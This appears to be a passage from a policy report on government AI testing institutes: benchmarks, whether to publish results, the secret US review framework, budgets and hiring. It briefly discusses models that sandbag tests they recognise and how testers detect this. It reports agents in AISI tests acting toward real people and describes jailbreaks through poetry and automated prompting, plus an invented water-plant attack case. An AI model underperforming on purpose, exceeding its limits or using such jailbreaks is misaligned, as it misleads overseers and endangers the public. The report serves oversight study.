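The evaluation was also politically convenient. President Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for evaluations of Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. The measurements may well be right, but they don't show how CAISI would handle an equally bad result for an American company whose cooperation it needs.

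AISI has used downloadable models to study how quickly dangerous abilities spread. In its internal hacking tests in 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. Later tests found a smaller gap, although AISI warned that this did not predict whether downloadable models would match the latest jumps in ability. A government can use such findings to estimate roughly how long it has before anyone can download a model with skills that only a few companies' models have today. Developers have little reason to work this out for the industry as a whole.

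### Tests built with companies

Government institutes can also develop tests with private companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, published a benchmark called DualChem under a research agreement with CAISSI. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

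Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best scored about 67%. Models answered most of the questions even when they identified that the answer might have a harmful use. FedScoop reports that this surprised Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, who had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. System cards rarely allow this kind of comparison because each developer chooses its own tests.

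Sehwag said the team also wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from using a model. Accuracy on 600 questions isn't enough to measure that, so researchers would have to give one group of novices an AI system and another only ordinary sources, then compare what each group could do.

Scale also has commercial ties to the industry it tests. It sells services to AI developers, and Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. Nothing suggests that this affected DualChem. But the people who write a benchmark decide which answers count as correct and how difficult the questions are, and they could let a favoured customer see the questions in advance. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn the answers, which makes the scores more reliable but the questions harder for outsiders to check.

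CAISSI could limit the risk by running the models itself and writing some questions that Scale never sees. If one company's models did much better on Scale's questions than on the government's, and its rivals' models didn't, officials would have reason to suspect a leak.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could build similar benchmarks in any field the government cares about. If CAISI accepted that offer for every field, it could become as dependent on Scale as it once was on developers. Whittlestone and Clark saw a place for contractors but wanted governments to set the objectives and own the core tools. AISI's work with SpecterOps raises fewer such concerns because SpecterOps is a security firm that doesn't train frontier models.

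### Access by agreement

CAISI has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also hand over new models before release, but it later removed the details from its website, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

A company that gives access voluntarily can decide which version to supply, how early to supply it and whether to switch off the safeguards. It can also withhold a model that it uses only internally. An institute that publishes a damaging result risks getting less access next time, so its staff have a reason to be tactful even if nobody asks them to be. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments at least make developers report their models' capabilities and any incidents, so that officials know which models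 exist.

Testers have little time even when a company cooperates fully. AISI spent four days running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and OpenAI published the system card four days later. An institute can run many attempts at once, but it can't learn from a mistake until it has seen some results. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to break in. With a model that slow, in four days testers could run the test, fix a problem and run it again, but not a third time.

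Public bodies can avoid negotiating with developers by testing released products. In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested four widely used AI platforms and found that all four could produce information useful to an attacker, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Once all the strongest models pass a test, it is no longer useful for comparing them. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models were improving faster than the benchmarks used to measure them. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer than it did, and during 2026 it has repeatedly raised its forecasts of AI's hacking ability. An institute therefore has to start building its next test before it knows how models will do on the current one.

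A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. This matters less when the model succeeds at something difficult. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have pretended to break into Zero Energy. But a model could fail on purpose, and testers might mistake that for a lack of skill. Testers can look for signs of deliberate failure in the model's written reasoning, or train it briefly on correct solutions to see whether its score jumps. Both methods need more access than an ordinary customer has.

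Tests of how a model chooses to behave are more vulnerable, because a model that refuses to steal a password in an obvious simulation might not refuse in a real company. Testers could make the simulation more realistic or use real systems, but then mistakes could hurt people outside the test. DataCentreNews UK reported that in 2026 some AI agents that AISI was testing took actions directed at real people and organisations, although the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. AISI kept internet access off for Zero Energy, which was safer but denied the models information that a real attacker could look up.

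### From a test result to an effect on society

Even if an institute could measure perfectly what a model can do, legislators would still have most of the work of estimating its effects. Hacking skills can help defenders as well as attackers, and Zero Energy measured only attack. The British government is studying defence separately. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes how the government's cyber coordination centre has been exploring the use of frontier models to defend public services.

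The persuasion study comes closer to measuring a social effect because it recorded changes in real people's opinions, but it still leaves much unmeasured. As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign got 5% of voters to have one conversation like those in the study. If the AI moved each of them by 12.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale, the average opinion across all voters would shift by about 0.6 points, falling to about 0.1 if the effect on each person faded to 1.9 points. The shift would be larger if people talked to the AI every week, and smaller if the other side used AI too. The calculation also doesn't show how many votes would change.

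To make a better estimate, a government would need to know how many people discuss politics with AI systems, how often, and who is trying to persuade them. AISI can't find that out by testing models. AI companies and messaging platforms hold most of that information.

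## Should governments publish what they find, and who should control it?

A government that tests AI models should usually publish its methods and main results, and hold back only the details that would help someone do harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) broadly works this way. Its American counterpart, now called CAISI, also published evaluations until June 2026, when administration officials reportedly told it to stop.

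### The case for publication

Legislators need test results when they vote on AI bills. In early December 2026, members of Congress were weighing three proposals on frontier models. They could read a detailed British government test of OpenAI's newest models, but nothing comparable from CAISSI.

Buyers need published findings too. CAISI warned them about security in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Courts could also use government findings. A state suing a developer over a false statement about risk would have a stronger case with test results that didn't come from the company.

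Publication also lets other experts find mistakes. AISI disclosed a setup error in its Zero Energy test, so readers could allow for it. In 1984, OTA was able to refuse to withdraw its missile defence paper partly because outside experts had reviewed it.

Regular publication also makes a tester harder to pressure, because outsiders notice a missing report only if they expect one. If an institute has reported on every major model for two years, a minister who blocks the next report will have to explain the gap.

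Governments, like developers reporting their own tests, can mislead readers by publishing selectively, even if each report is accurate. CAISI's published work has included several unfavourable findings about Chinese models. If it kept similar findings about American models secret, buyers would get a distorted comparison.

### The case for secrecy

Some findings would help attackers. If testers publish a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, anyone who reads it can use it until the developer fixes the problem. A developer that knew the exact questions and pass mark in a test of dangerous skills could also adjust its model to score just below the mark.

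Reports on unreleased models can expose trade secrets, such as a planned feature or an unusually effective training method. A company that expects embarrassment may stop cooperating, and CAISI has no legal power to make it continue. The early agreements that gave the American government access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

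It's hard to tell how many companies would withdraw. Four developers let METR examine their internal models in 2026 even though they had no right to approve its report, and OpenAI publicly asked the government to strengthen CAISSI. But neither example shows what a company would do if a government report delayed a launch or lost it a large customer.

Secrecy can discourage cooperation too. Semafor reported industry concern that companies might stay out of the government's review process because they didn't know enough about it. Secret files also need protection. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

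Governments have a strong case for keeping secret the exact phrasing that defeats a safeguard, but a much weaker one for hiding the fact that the safeguard failed. In December 2026, American agencies warned the public about weaknesses in current cryptography without naming the affected algorithms or explaining how to exploit them.

### How the United States stopped publishing

CAISSI, then called CAISI, was still publishing in spring 2026, and released an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. But its leadership was already unstable, because in April the White House had removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May, the Commerce Department took down its page on the new testing agreements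 without explanation, ARY News reported.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

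The order also called for a voluntary framework for developers of these models. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Developers and officials would choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

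A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary of the Journal's report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, who expected CAISI to continue testing models for the government.

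Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because publishing helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

Despite the pause, CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited this assessment and asked why CAISI had been unable to publish other reports. He also asked whether CAISI would still test Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, since it had reportedly stopped publishing those results. By then Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned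 after about three months.

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with invited companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it.

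Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covered closed models that had state-of-the-art abilities and posed national security risks, but it did not clearly define either condition. It excluded open models, which anyone can download. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials would share the review, rather than one agency handling it alone.

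In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, with the head of its parent institute serving as acting director (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News). Two former government officials told the AP anonymously that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

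### The administration's explanations

The administration has never given a full public explanation. The Journal's sources linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. In October a White House official blamed the planned staff move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions.

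A lawsuit has led officials to give more detail about the framework. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

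On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of the records. Twenty-eight of the records were messages to AI companies identifying the trusted partners that could use a model before its release. The government said it had derived these names from companies' confidential customer lists. That is a good reason to withhold the names, especially since a thief could also use them to learn which organisations had access to a powerful unreleased model.

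The framework is seven pages long. The government cited an exemption for classified information and claimed that disclosing what it withheld could cause "grave damage to national security". But in August, a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by telling Axios that officials needn't "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. The executive order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. Officials may have classified some or all of the document later, or the August official may have been imprecise.

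The framework may well contain security arrangements that would help someone steal a model. But the government could remove those passages and publish the rest, such as what companies agree to and who makes the decisions. The government said it could not reasonably separate any part for release, and as of early November no court was known to have ruled on that claim.

The last of the 30 records is a draft of the executive order that discusses the government's legal authority. The government withheld it as privileged advice, so the public can't see its legal reasoning. The reasoning matters because outsiders disagree about how voluntary the process is. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. Companies might therefore treat a request for early access as an order, whatever the framework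 says.

The secrecy has critics on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about excessive regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", as Fortune (2026) reported. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules while most open-source developers have not.

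### What Britain publishes

AISI's Zero Energy report named both OpenAI models, gave their success counts, running times and costs, and described the test's main weaknesses. This was enough detail for a legislator to understand the danger and for other researchers to question the result, but it didn't give criminals a method for attacking a real company. The report came out 14 days after OpenAI's system card, so it didn't reveal an unannounced product.

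The institute does not publish everything in this form. In May 2024, it released test results for five models that it identified only by colour. This protected the developers and still showed what AI could do in general, but buyers couldn't tell which models to avoid.

AISI can share more with developers and other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, than with the public. Outsiders have trouble judging how much companies influence its public reports. A company should be able to correct factual errors and point out trade secrets, but it shouldn't have a veto. AISI could reassure readers by stating in each report whether the developer saw a draft and what changes the developer requested.

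AISI publishes even though it is part of a government department, so working close to ministers doesn't in itself prevent a testing body from doing so. Supporters of CAISI's move towards the White House told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The government could have those benefits and still let CAISI publish.

### Rules for publishing test results

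An institute needs to settle its publication rules before it has an awkward result. Five rules would deal with most of the conflict between openness and security:

- **Publish methods and headline results.** The report should name the model and say what the testers measured, how many attempts they made, whether safeguards were on and how certain the result is.
- **Hold back dangerous detail.** This includes working attack code, prompts that defeat safeguards, unused test questions and genuine trade secrets. Embarrassment to a company or minister should not count as a reason.
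- **Brief cleared legislators.** A small group from all the main parties should see the withheld material, so that the executive isn't the only judge of its own secrecy.
- **Set a deadline.** The report should come out when the developer releases the model, or 90 days after the test if that is earlier. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.
- **Record every refusal.** A public register should list what the institute has withheld, the reason, the official who decided and the date when someone will reconsider.

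The American government has shown that such a register is possible. Its index in the Protect Democracy case describes each withheld record without revealing the contents. The government produced that index only after a lawsuit, but an institute could add an entry whenever it withheld something. If even a model's name were secret, the register could use a code name until the model launched.

Briefing legislators does not replace publication. A member who learns something in a classified briefing can't repeat it in debate, and may not be able to ask an outside expert whether it is true. She can still tell her colleagues that officials are withholding too much, or press for an earlier release.

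### An invented result under these rules

Suppose an institute tests a model 30 days before its launch, with the safeguards on. The testers find a way of phrasing requests that makes the model write working code to shut down the pumps at a water plant. The phrasing works in 14 of 20 attempts.

The institute tells the developer that day and warns the agency responsible for protecting water systems. Within a week it briefs the cleared legislators. The developer changes the safeguards, and when the testers try again, the model succeeds only once in 20 attempts.

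The developer then reads a draft of the public report. It corrects a version number and asks the institute to remove a reference to an unannounced feature. It also wants the figure of 14 out of 20 left out because it has fixed the problem. The institute removes the reference but keeps the figure, since readers need it to judge how much the fix achieved.

On launch day the institute publishes both results and describes the task in general terms. It explains that one success in 20 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 25%, so a water company shouldn't assume that the danger has gone. The institute leaves the phrasing, the code and the make of the pump controller out of the report. It records in the register that it has withheld these details because they could help attackers, and that it will reconsider in a year.

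Suppose the company threatens to stop sharing models if the report is published, and a minister wants to withhold all of it. Fear of losing access isn't a permitted reason for withholding. The minister could still block the report, but the refusal would appear in the register under the minister's name, and the cleared legislators would know the report's contents.

If anyone could already download the model, the developer could not fix copies on other people's computers, so the institute might have to keep the phrasing secret for much longer. But it should publish the general warning sooner, because water companies would have to protect themselves.

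### Protecting the people who decide

Good rules are of little use if an official can ignore them or dismiss the person who applies them. Legislators can protect a testing or assessment body by giving its head a fixed term, having the parties share control of its board, setting its budget themselves and requiring it by law to report. Existing bodies differ widely in which of these protections they have.

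| | Fixed term for its head | Board shared by the parties | Budget set by the legislature | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | No | No | Congress provides money through the Commerce Department | No |
| AISI (UK) | No | No | Parliament approves the department's total; ministers decide AISI's share | No |
| GAO (US) | 15 years | No | Yes | Yes, to Congress |
| OTA (US, closed in 1995) | Six years, but the board could dismiss the director | Yes, evenly split | Yes | Yes, every year |
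| TAB (Germany) | No, but its host institute has a five-year contract | Yes, by consensus | Yes | Yes, under its contract |

A fixed term could have helped CAISI, whose last two directors served for four days and about three months. But Congress may struggle to protect the head of an executive agency from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The head of GAO is safer because GAO belongs to Congress.

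A shared board makes it harder for one party to control the findings, but it could also give each party a veto over publication. To avoid this, the law could require reports to be published unless a majority that includes members of both main parties votes to withhold them.

When the legislature controls an assessment body's budget, the body is protected from ministers but exposed to legislators, as OTA was. CAISI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

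A legal duty to report would have applied most directly to what happened in June 2026, when officials told CAISI to stop all its public reports. They could not lawfully have done so if Congress had required CAISI to publish each evaluation or record a reason for withholding it. The duty would have to be firmly worded. Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", and the executive order uses the same words about sharing the NSA's assessments. Both let officials decide that no publication is appropriate.

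Another problem is that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. But several rely on the Defense Department, which also includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

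AISI has none of the four protections in full, yet it publishes far more than CAISSI. It can do so because British ministers have allowed it to, and a future minister could change that as quickly as American officials did. A measure pending in Congress would establish CAISSI in law. Congress could amend it to include a duty to publish and a register of refusals, without giving the centre any new power over AI companies.

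## What staff, money and equipment does a government need?

An office that advises legislators on AI can do useful work with about 20 people and a few million dollars a year. Testing frontier models for several kinds of danger takes a hundred or more specialists and tens of millions. Britain spends at the higher level, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, does not. More money alone wouldn't give the United States the capacity to do this testing, because few people can do the work and AI companies pay them far more than governments do.

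### Current budgets

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. It received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, therefore puts its total budget for 2026 at about $15 million.

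Britain's AISI gets £66 million a year, or about $89 million. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million but did not say how many years the money must cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

| | Annual money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Up to $10 million, plus the loan | Six teams, none of them hiring in September 2026 |
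| AISI (UK) | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| AI Office (EU) | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| GAO's technology team (US) | Part of GAO's budget | 49 analysts in 2019, with plans for 140 |

These bodies do different jobs, so the figures are only a rough guide. The AI Office also enforces the AI Act, and GAO's analysts cover every technology that interests Congress.

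Even AISI's budget would not cover developing one state-of-the-art model. Investors value Anthropic alone at $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a government doesn't need to match the developers' spending, but it does have to hire from the same small group of people.

CAISSI may soon get more funding. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, although Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the figure to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount.

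The administration has asked for $28 million for 2027, up from $11 million. But it also wants to cut the laboratory programmes of NIST, the centre's parent agency, from $844 million to $729 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December, and temporary funding was due to run out on the 11th (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

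IFP estimated what the centre would need by listing the tasks in the president's AI Action Plan and working out the staff for each one after talking to organisations that test AI. It then added contractors at 10% and computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. A limited centre that ran basic tests would cost $26 million a year, and one equipped for every task would cost $84 million, close to what Britain spends. The higher figure depends heavily on the list of tasks. About $10 million of it would go on sharing findings, working with industry and promoting American standards abroad, and a country that mainly wanted to know how dangerous the models are could do less of that.

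### What $6 million would buy

The most recent request for a revived OTA was for $6 million. If each post costs $220,000 a year, including salary, benefits, office space and administration, that would pay for about 27 people and leave nothing for contractors, expert meetings or paid access to AI models. IFP assumes each post costs about $350,000, starting from a salary of $195,200. At that rate, the money would cover 17 people.

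A more sensible plan would be to hire 20 people at $220,000 each and keep the remaining $1.6 million for other costs. If four of them managed and supported the office, the other 16 could work as analysts, giving it 3,520 analyst days a year at 220 working days each. Answering one question from each of the 535 voting members of Congress, at three days per answer, would take 1,605 of those days. A long study by a team of three over 18 months, as at OTA, takes about 990. Each year, the office could therefore answer one question from every member and finish about two long studies.

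Such an office could explain a bill's definitions, compare policy options, read system cards critically and tell a committee which test records to demand. It could also pay a university to run a small experiment. But it couldn't build a simulated network like AISI's Zero Energy or test each new frontier model in the few days before release. It would probably have at most one specialist in biological weapons, and would lose that expertise if the specialist resigned.

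### Why specialists are hard to hire

Most job offers at the UK's AI Security Institute are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its August 2026 advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The top of that range is worth about $195,000, almost the same as the $195,200 maximum on the ordinary American federal pay scale. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. An offer of $2 million would be about ten times either government maximum.

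Governments are also slow to hire. American federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a post in 2023. AISI puts applicants for its technical programme manager job through a screening interview, a take-home test and three more interviews. Successful candidates then need security clearance, for which they should normally have lived in Britain for five years. CAISI employs only US citizens, which rules out many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies.

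CAISSI's immediate problem, though, is that it isn't hiring. On 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* described six teams and stated that none had openings. The bill in Congress would also cap the number of technical experts the centre could appoint. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that too.

Job security has also been poor. In February 2025 Axios reported that all probationary employees at NIST expected to lose their jobs. Probationary employees are recent hires, so such cuts fall hardest on a new organisation. That October the Commerce Department laid off staff at several agencies, including NIST. Axios reported that a judge temporarily blocked the firings, which the White House budget office put at about 600 and a department official at about 440. The loss of two CAISI directors in 2026 made the centre look even less stable.

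GAO has lost many people from its internal IT unit. In its plan for 2027 to 2032, it promises to simplify how it hires AI and data specialists, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026).

A specialist may accept lower pay because she believes in the work, but she is less likely to do so if the job could disappear within a year.

### What has helped with recruitment

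AISI pays its technical staff outside the normal civil-service framework for digital jobs. At the top level, it adds a technical allowance of £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. It pays pension contributions of 28.97% on the base salary only, so the allowance nearly doubles pay without raising pension costs. The United States can also exceed its ordinary pay limit by using special job categories for senior scientists, and IFP thinks CAISSI would need them for its team leaders.

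AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its approach can work. Pay may not be the main reason they joined, since the institute also offers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the chance to influence a government.

Governments can also hire people for a limited time. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISSI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". People who have just left a developer know the latest methods, and it is easier to give up a company salary for two years than for a whole career. But if everyone on a team of 100 stayed for two years, the institute would have to replace 50 people a year. If each post took 100 days to fill, about 14 would be vacant at any time unless managers started recruiting before people left.

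Fellowships and secondments bring in people a government could not hire permanently. One CAISSI team takes research associates through a National Academies programme twice a year, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and partnerships with non-profits. Other agencies can also lend staff, but IFP considers such loans a stopgap that could not sustain even its limited centre. Temporary staff work best alongside permanent staff who maintain the tests and remember why an earlier result was wrong.

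### Staff who come from developers, or go to them

A recruit who owns shares in an AI developer could lose more by selling them than by taking the cut in salary. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the institute, which he told The New York Times was an "expensive" choice. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. Ignoring the effect of new shares, a stake worth $10,000 then would be worth about $2.5 million now.

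American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Ethics rules also generally bar new employees for a year from working on specific matters that involve a former employer. Former employees can never represent a company to the government on a contract, investigation or similar matter that they handled personally. Senior British civil servants have to apply for approval before taking many kinds of outside job within two years of leaving.

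These rules deal mainly with shares, contracts and lobbying. The American rules would let most evaluators join a developer's safety team soon after leaving government, with a good idea of how the government designs its tests. The rules also do little about an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company whose model she is testing.

Research on other fields suggests that the hope of a private job can affect officials' decisions, though not always by making them more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that the prospect of private jobs was generally associated with tougher enforcement by lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, perhaps because the lawyers wanted to show their skill. Neither study tested whether a waiting period before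 taking such jobs helps, and the AI institutes are too new to provide evidence of their own.

A government can also be too suspicious of people who have worked for AI developers. Collin Burns reportedly lost the job of CAISI director because of his ties to Anthropic, and he had also worked at OpenAI (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). If past work for a developer disqualifies people, the government loses most of those who have tested a frontier model before its release.

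A rule about employers and shares could easily miss less direct ties to AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a senior technology adviser in the Biden White House used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor, and some critics called this a conflict of interest.

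An institute could publish each specialist's recent employers and funders, and the companies whose models that person is barred from assessing. A team of 100 could work around such exclusions fairly easily, but in a team of ten, excluding three people from work on one company's models might leave nobody who could test those models properly.

### Computing power and secure facilities

Running a test on a finished model can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts at Zero Energy probably cost a few thousand dollars in total, judging by their median cost. Paying the people who designed and secured the network cost far more. By IFP's formula, computing would account for less than $6 million of the $84 million for a fully equipped centre.

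Testers need more equipment to run an open model on their own machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory. A server that can hold it needs around eight high-end AI chips and costs several hundred thousand dollars. Retraining the model, for example to check whether it deliberately did badly on a test, can take several times as much memory.

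Britain has given AISI priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which other researchers also use. The United States has a smaller shared facility, the National AI Research Resource, mainly for researchers and students. MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that a spending bill the House passed included $30 million for it.

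Testers also need secure computers and rooms. To test whether a chatbot would explain how to make anthrax, AISI's safeguards team used a program that sent it thousands of prompts until the chatbot produced a recipe. An institute has to keep such answers, unreleased models and unused test questions on computers that outsiders can't reach. For some work, it also needs rooms and networks approved for classified material. It can borrow these from a defence or intelligence agency, but that agency may then have a say in who sees the results.

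Equipment can't make up for a lack of access to models. IFP points out that the American agency that defends critical infrastructure still didn't have Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview weeks after its release to selected organisations. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

### What testers can do with public access

A team with no special access can still find serious faults. Academics in Italy got an AI model to give bomb-related instructions by writing their requests as poetry. NIST reports that CAISSI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone could download from June 2026. Testers can remove the safeguards from an open model like this, retrain it and run it as often as they like.

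Government testers can't switch off a closed product's safeguards, so a refusal may hide what the model can do. They also see the product only after its public release, and the company can change it during a test or suspend their account.

Even institutes with special access to AI companies don't see everything. AISI says its work with companies gives it privileged access to their development approaches, but the New York Times reports that AISI's researchers aren't told how companies train and create the top models. Both could be true if the companies explain their general methods but not the details.

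### Ways to work faster

AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. It could do this because it had already built the simulated networks and the software for running tests. An advisory office can prepare similarly by keeping up-to-date notes on questions likely to come up again, such as how each major bill defines a frontier model. When a member calls, an analyst would only have to check what had changed.

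Long studies could work like this too, as living reports that the office revises as the evidence changes, with a date on each finding. The International AI Safety Report moved in this direction in late 2025, with two short updates between its annual editions. If GAO's cybersecurity assessment had been a living report, GAO could have added a page on the Zero Energy result within days. Keeping a report current leaves staff less time for new subjects, however, so the office would have to decide at the start which reports to maintain and when to stop.

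A standing panel of experts could save more time. GAO and OTA usually brought together a new group for each study. An office could instead appoint perhaps 40 people for two years, and would then need to check their financial interests and arrange any security clearances only once. When a question came up, it could get three of them on a call the same afternoon. The panel might come to share the office's views too readily, so the office should replace some members every year and still invite outsiders to criticise its longer studies.

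AI tools can also speed up the work, and AISI tells applicants that it values willingness to use them. IFP notes that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn why it passed or failed a test. An AI system can sort those pages in minutes, but it will miss things. If it reads 1,000 records and flags 40 as suspicious, staff should also read a random sample of the other 960. Even if they read 60 and find nothing wrong, about 5% of the 960, or nearly 50 records, could still contain problems.

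The best tools come from the companies the institute is supposed to judge. A model might grade answers from a closely related model more leniently than answers from a competitor's model. The developer might also be able to see the government's test questions in its usage logs, or withdraw the tool during a dispute.

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab shows how quickly a public body can come to depend on AI companies. HM Treasury is giving the lab £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The arrangement may be harmless there, because the lab will study biological threats and has no role in regulating AI companies, but it would be a bad one for an institute that tests AI models. Such an institute should pay for its tools, never rely solely on a company's model to evaluate that company's products, and keep an open model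 on its own machines for its most sensitive work.

### What a small country or a US state can do

A small country can afford a team of about ten researchers, like the one that advises the German parliament, though it may not find 100 specialists at any price and can't expect a developer to hand over an unreleased model. The team should concentrate on questions that larger countries won't answer, such as whether a chatbot's safeguards work in the national language or what happens when local hospitals use AI to sort patients.

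Research on AI's effects within a country can be expensive. Britain plans to spend £10 million a year studying how AI will change jobs and industry, which is more than CAISSI's regular budget. But a small country can study its own tax, health and employment records, which foreign developers don't have.

A government can also borrow methods. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and NIST reports that the international network of testing institutes has published a list of key practices and open questions. Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026, the year after AISI's chief technology officer visited to advise the country's leaders.

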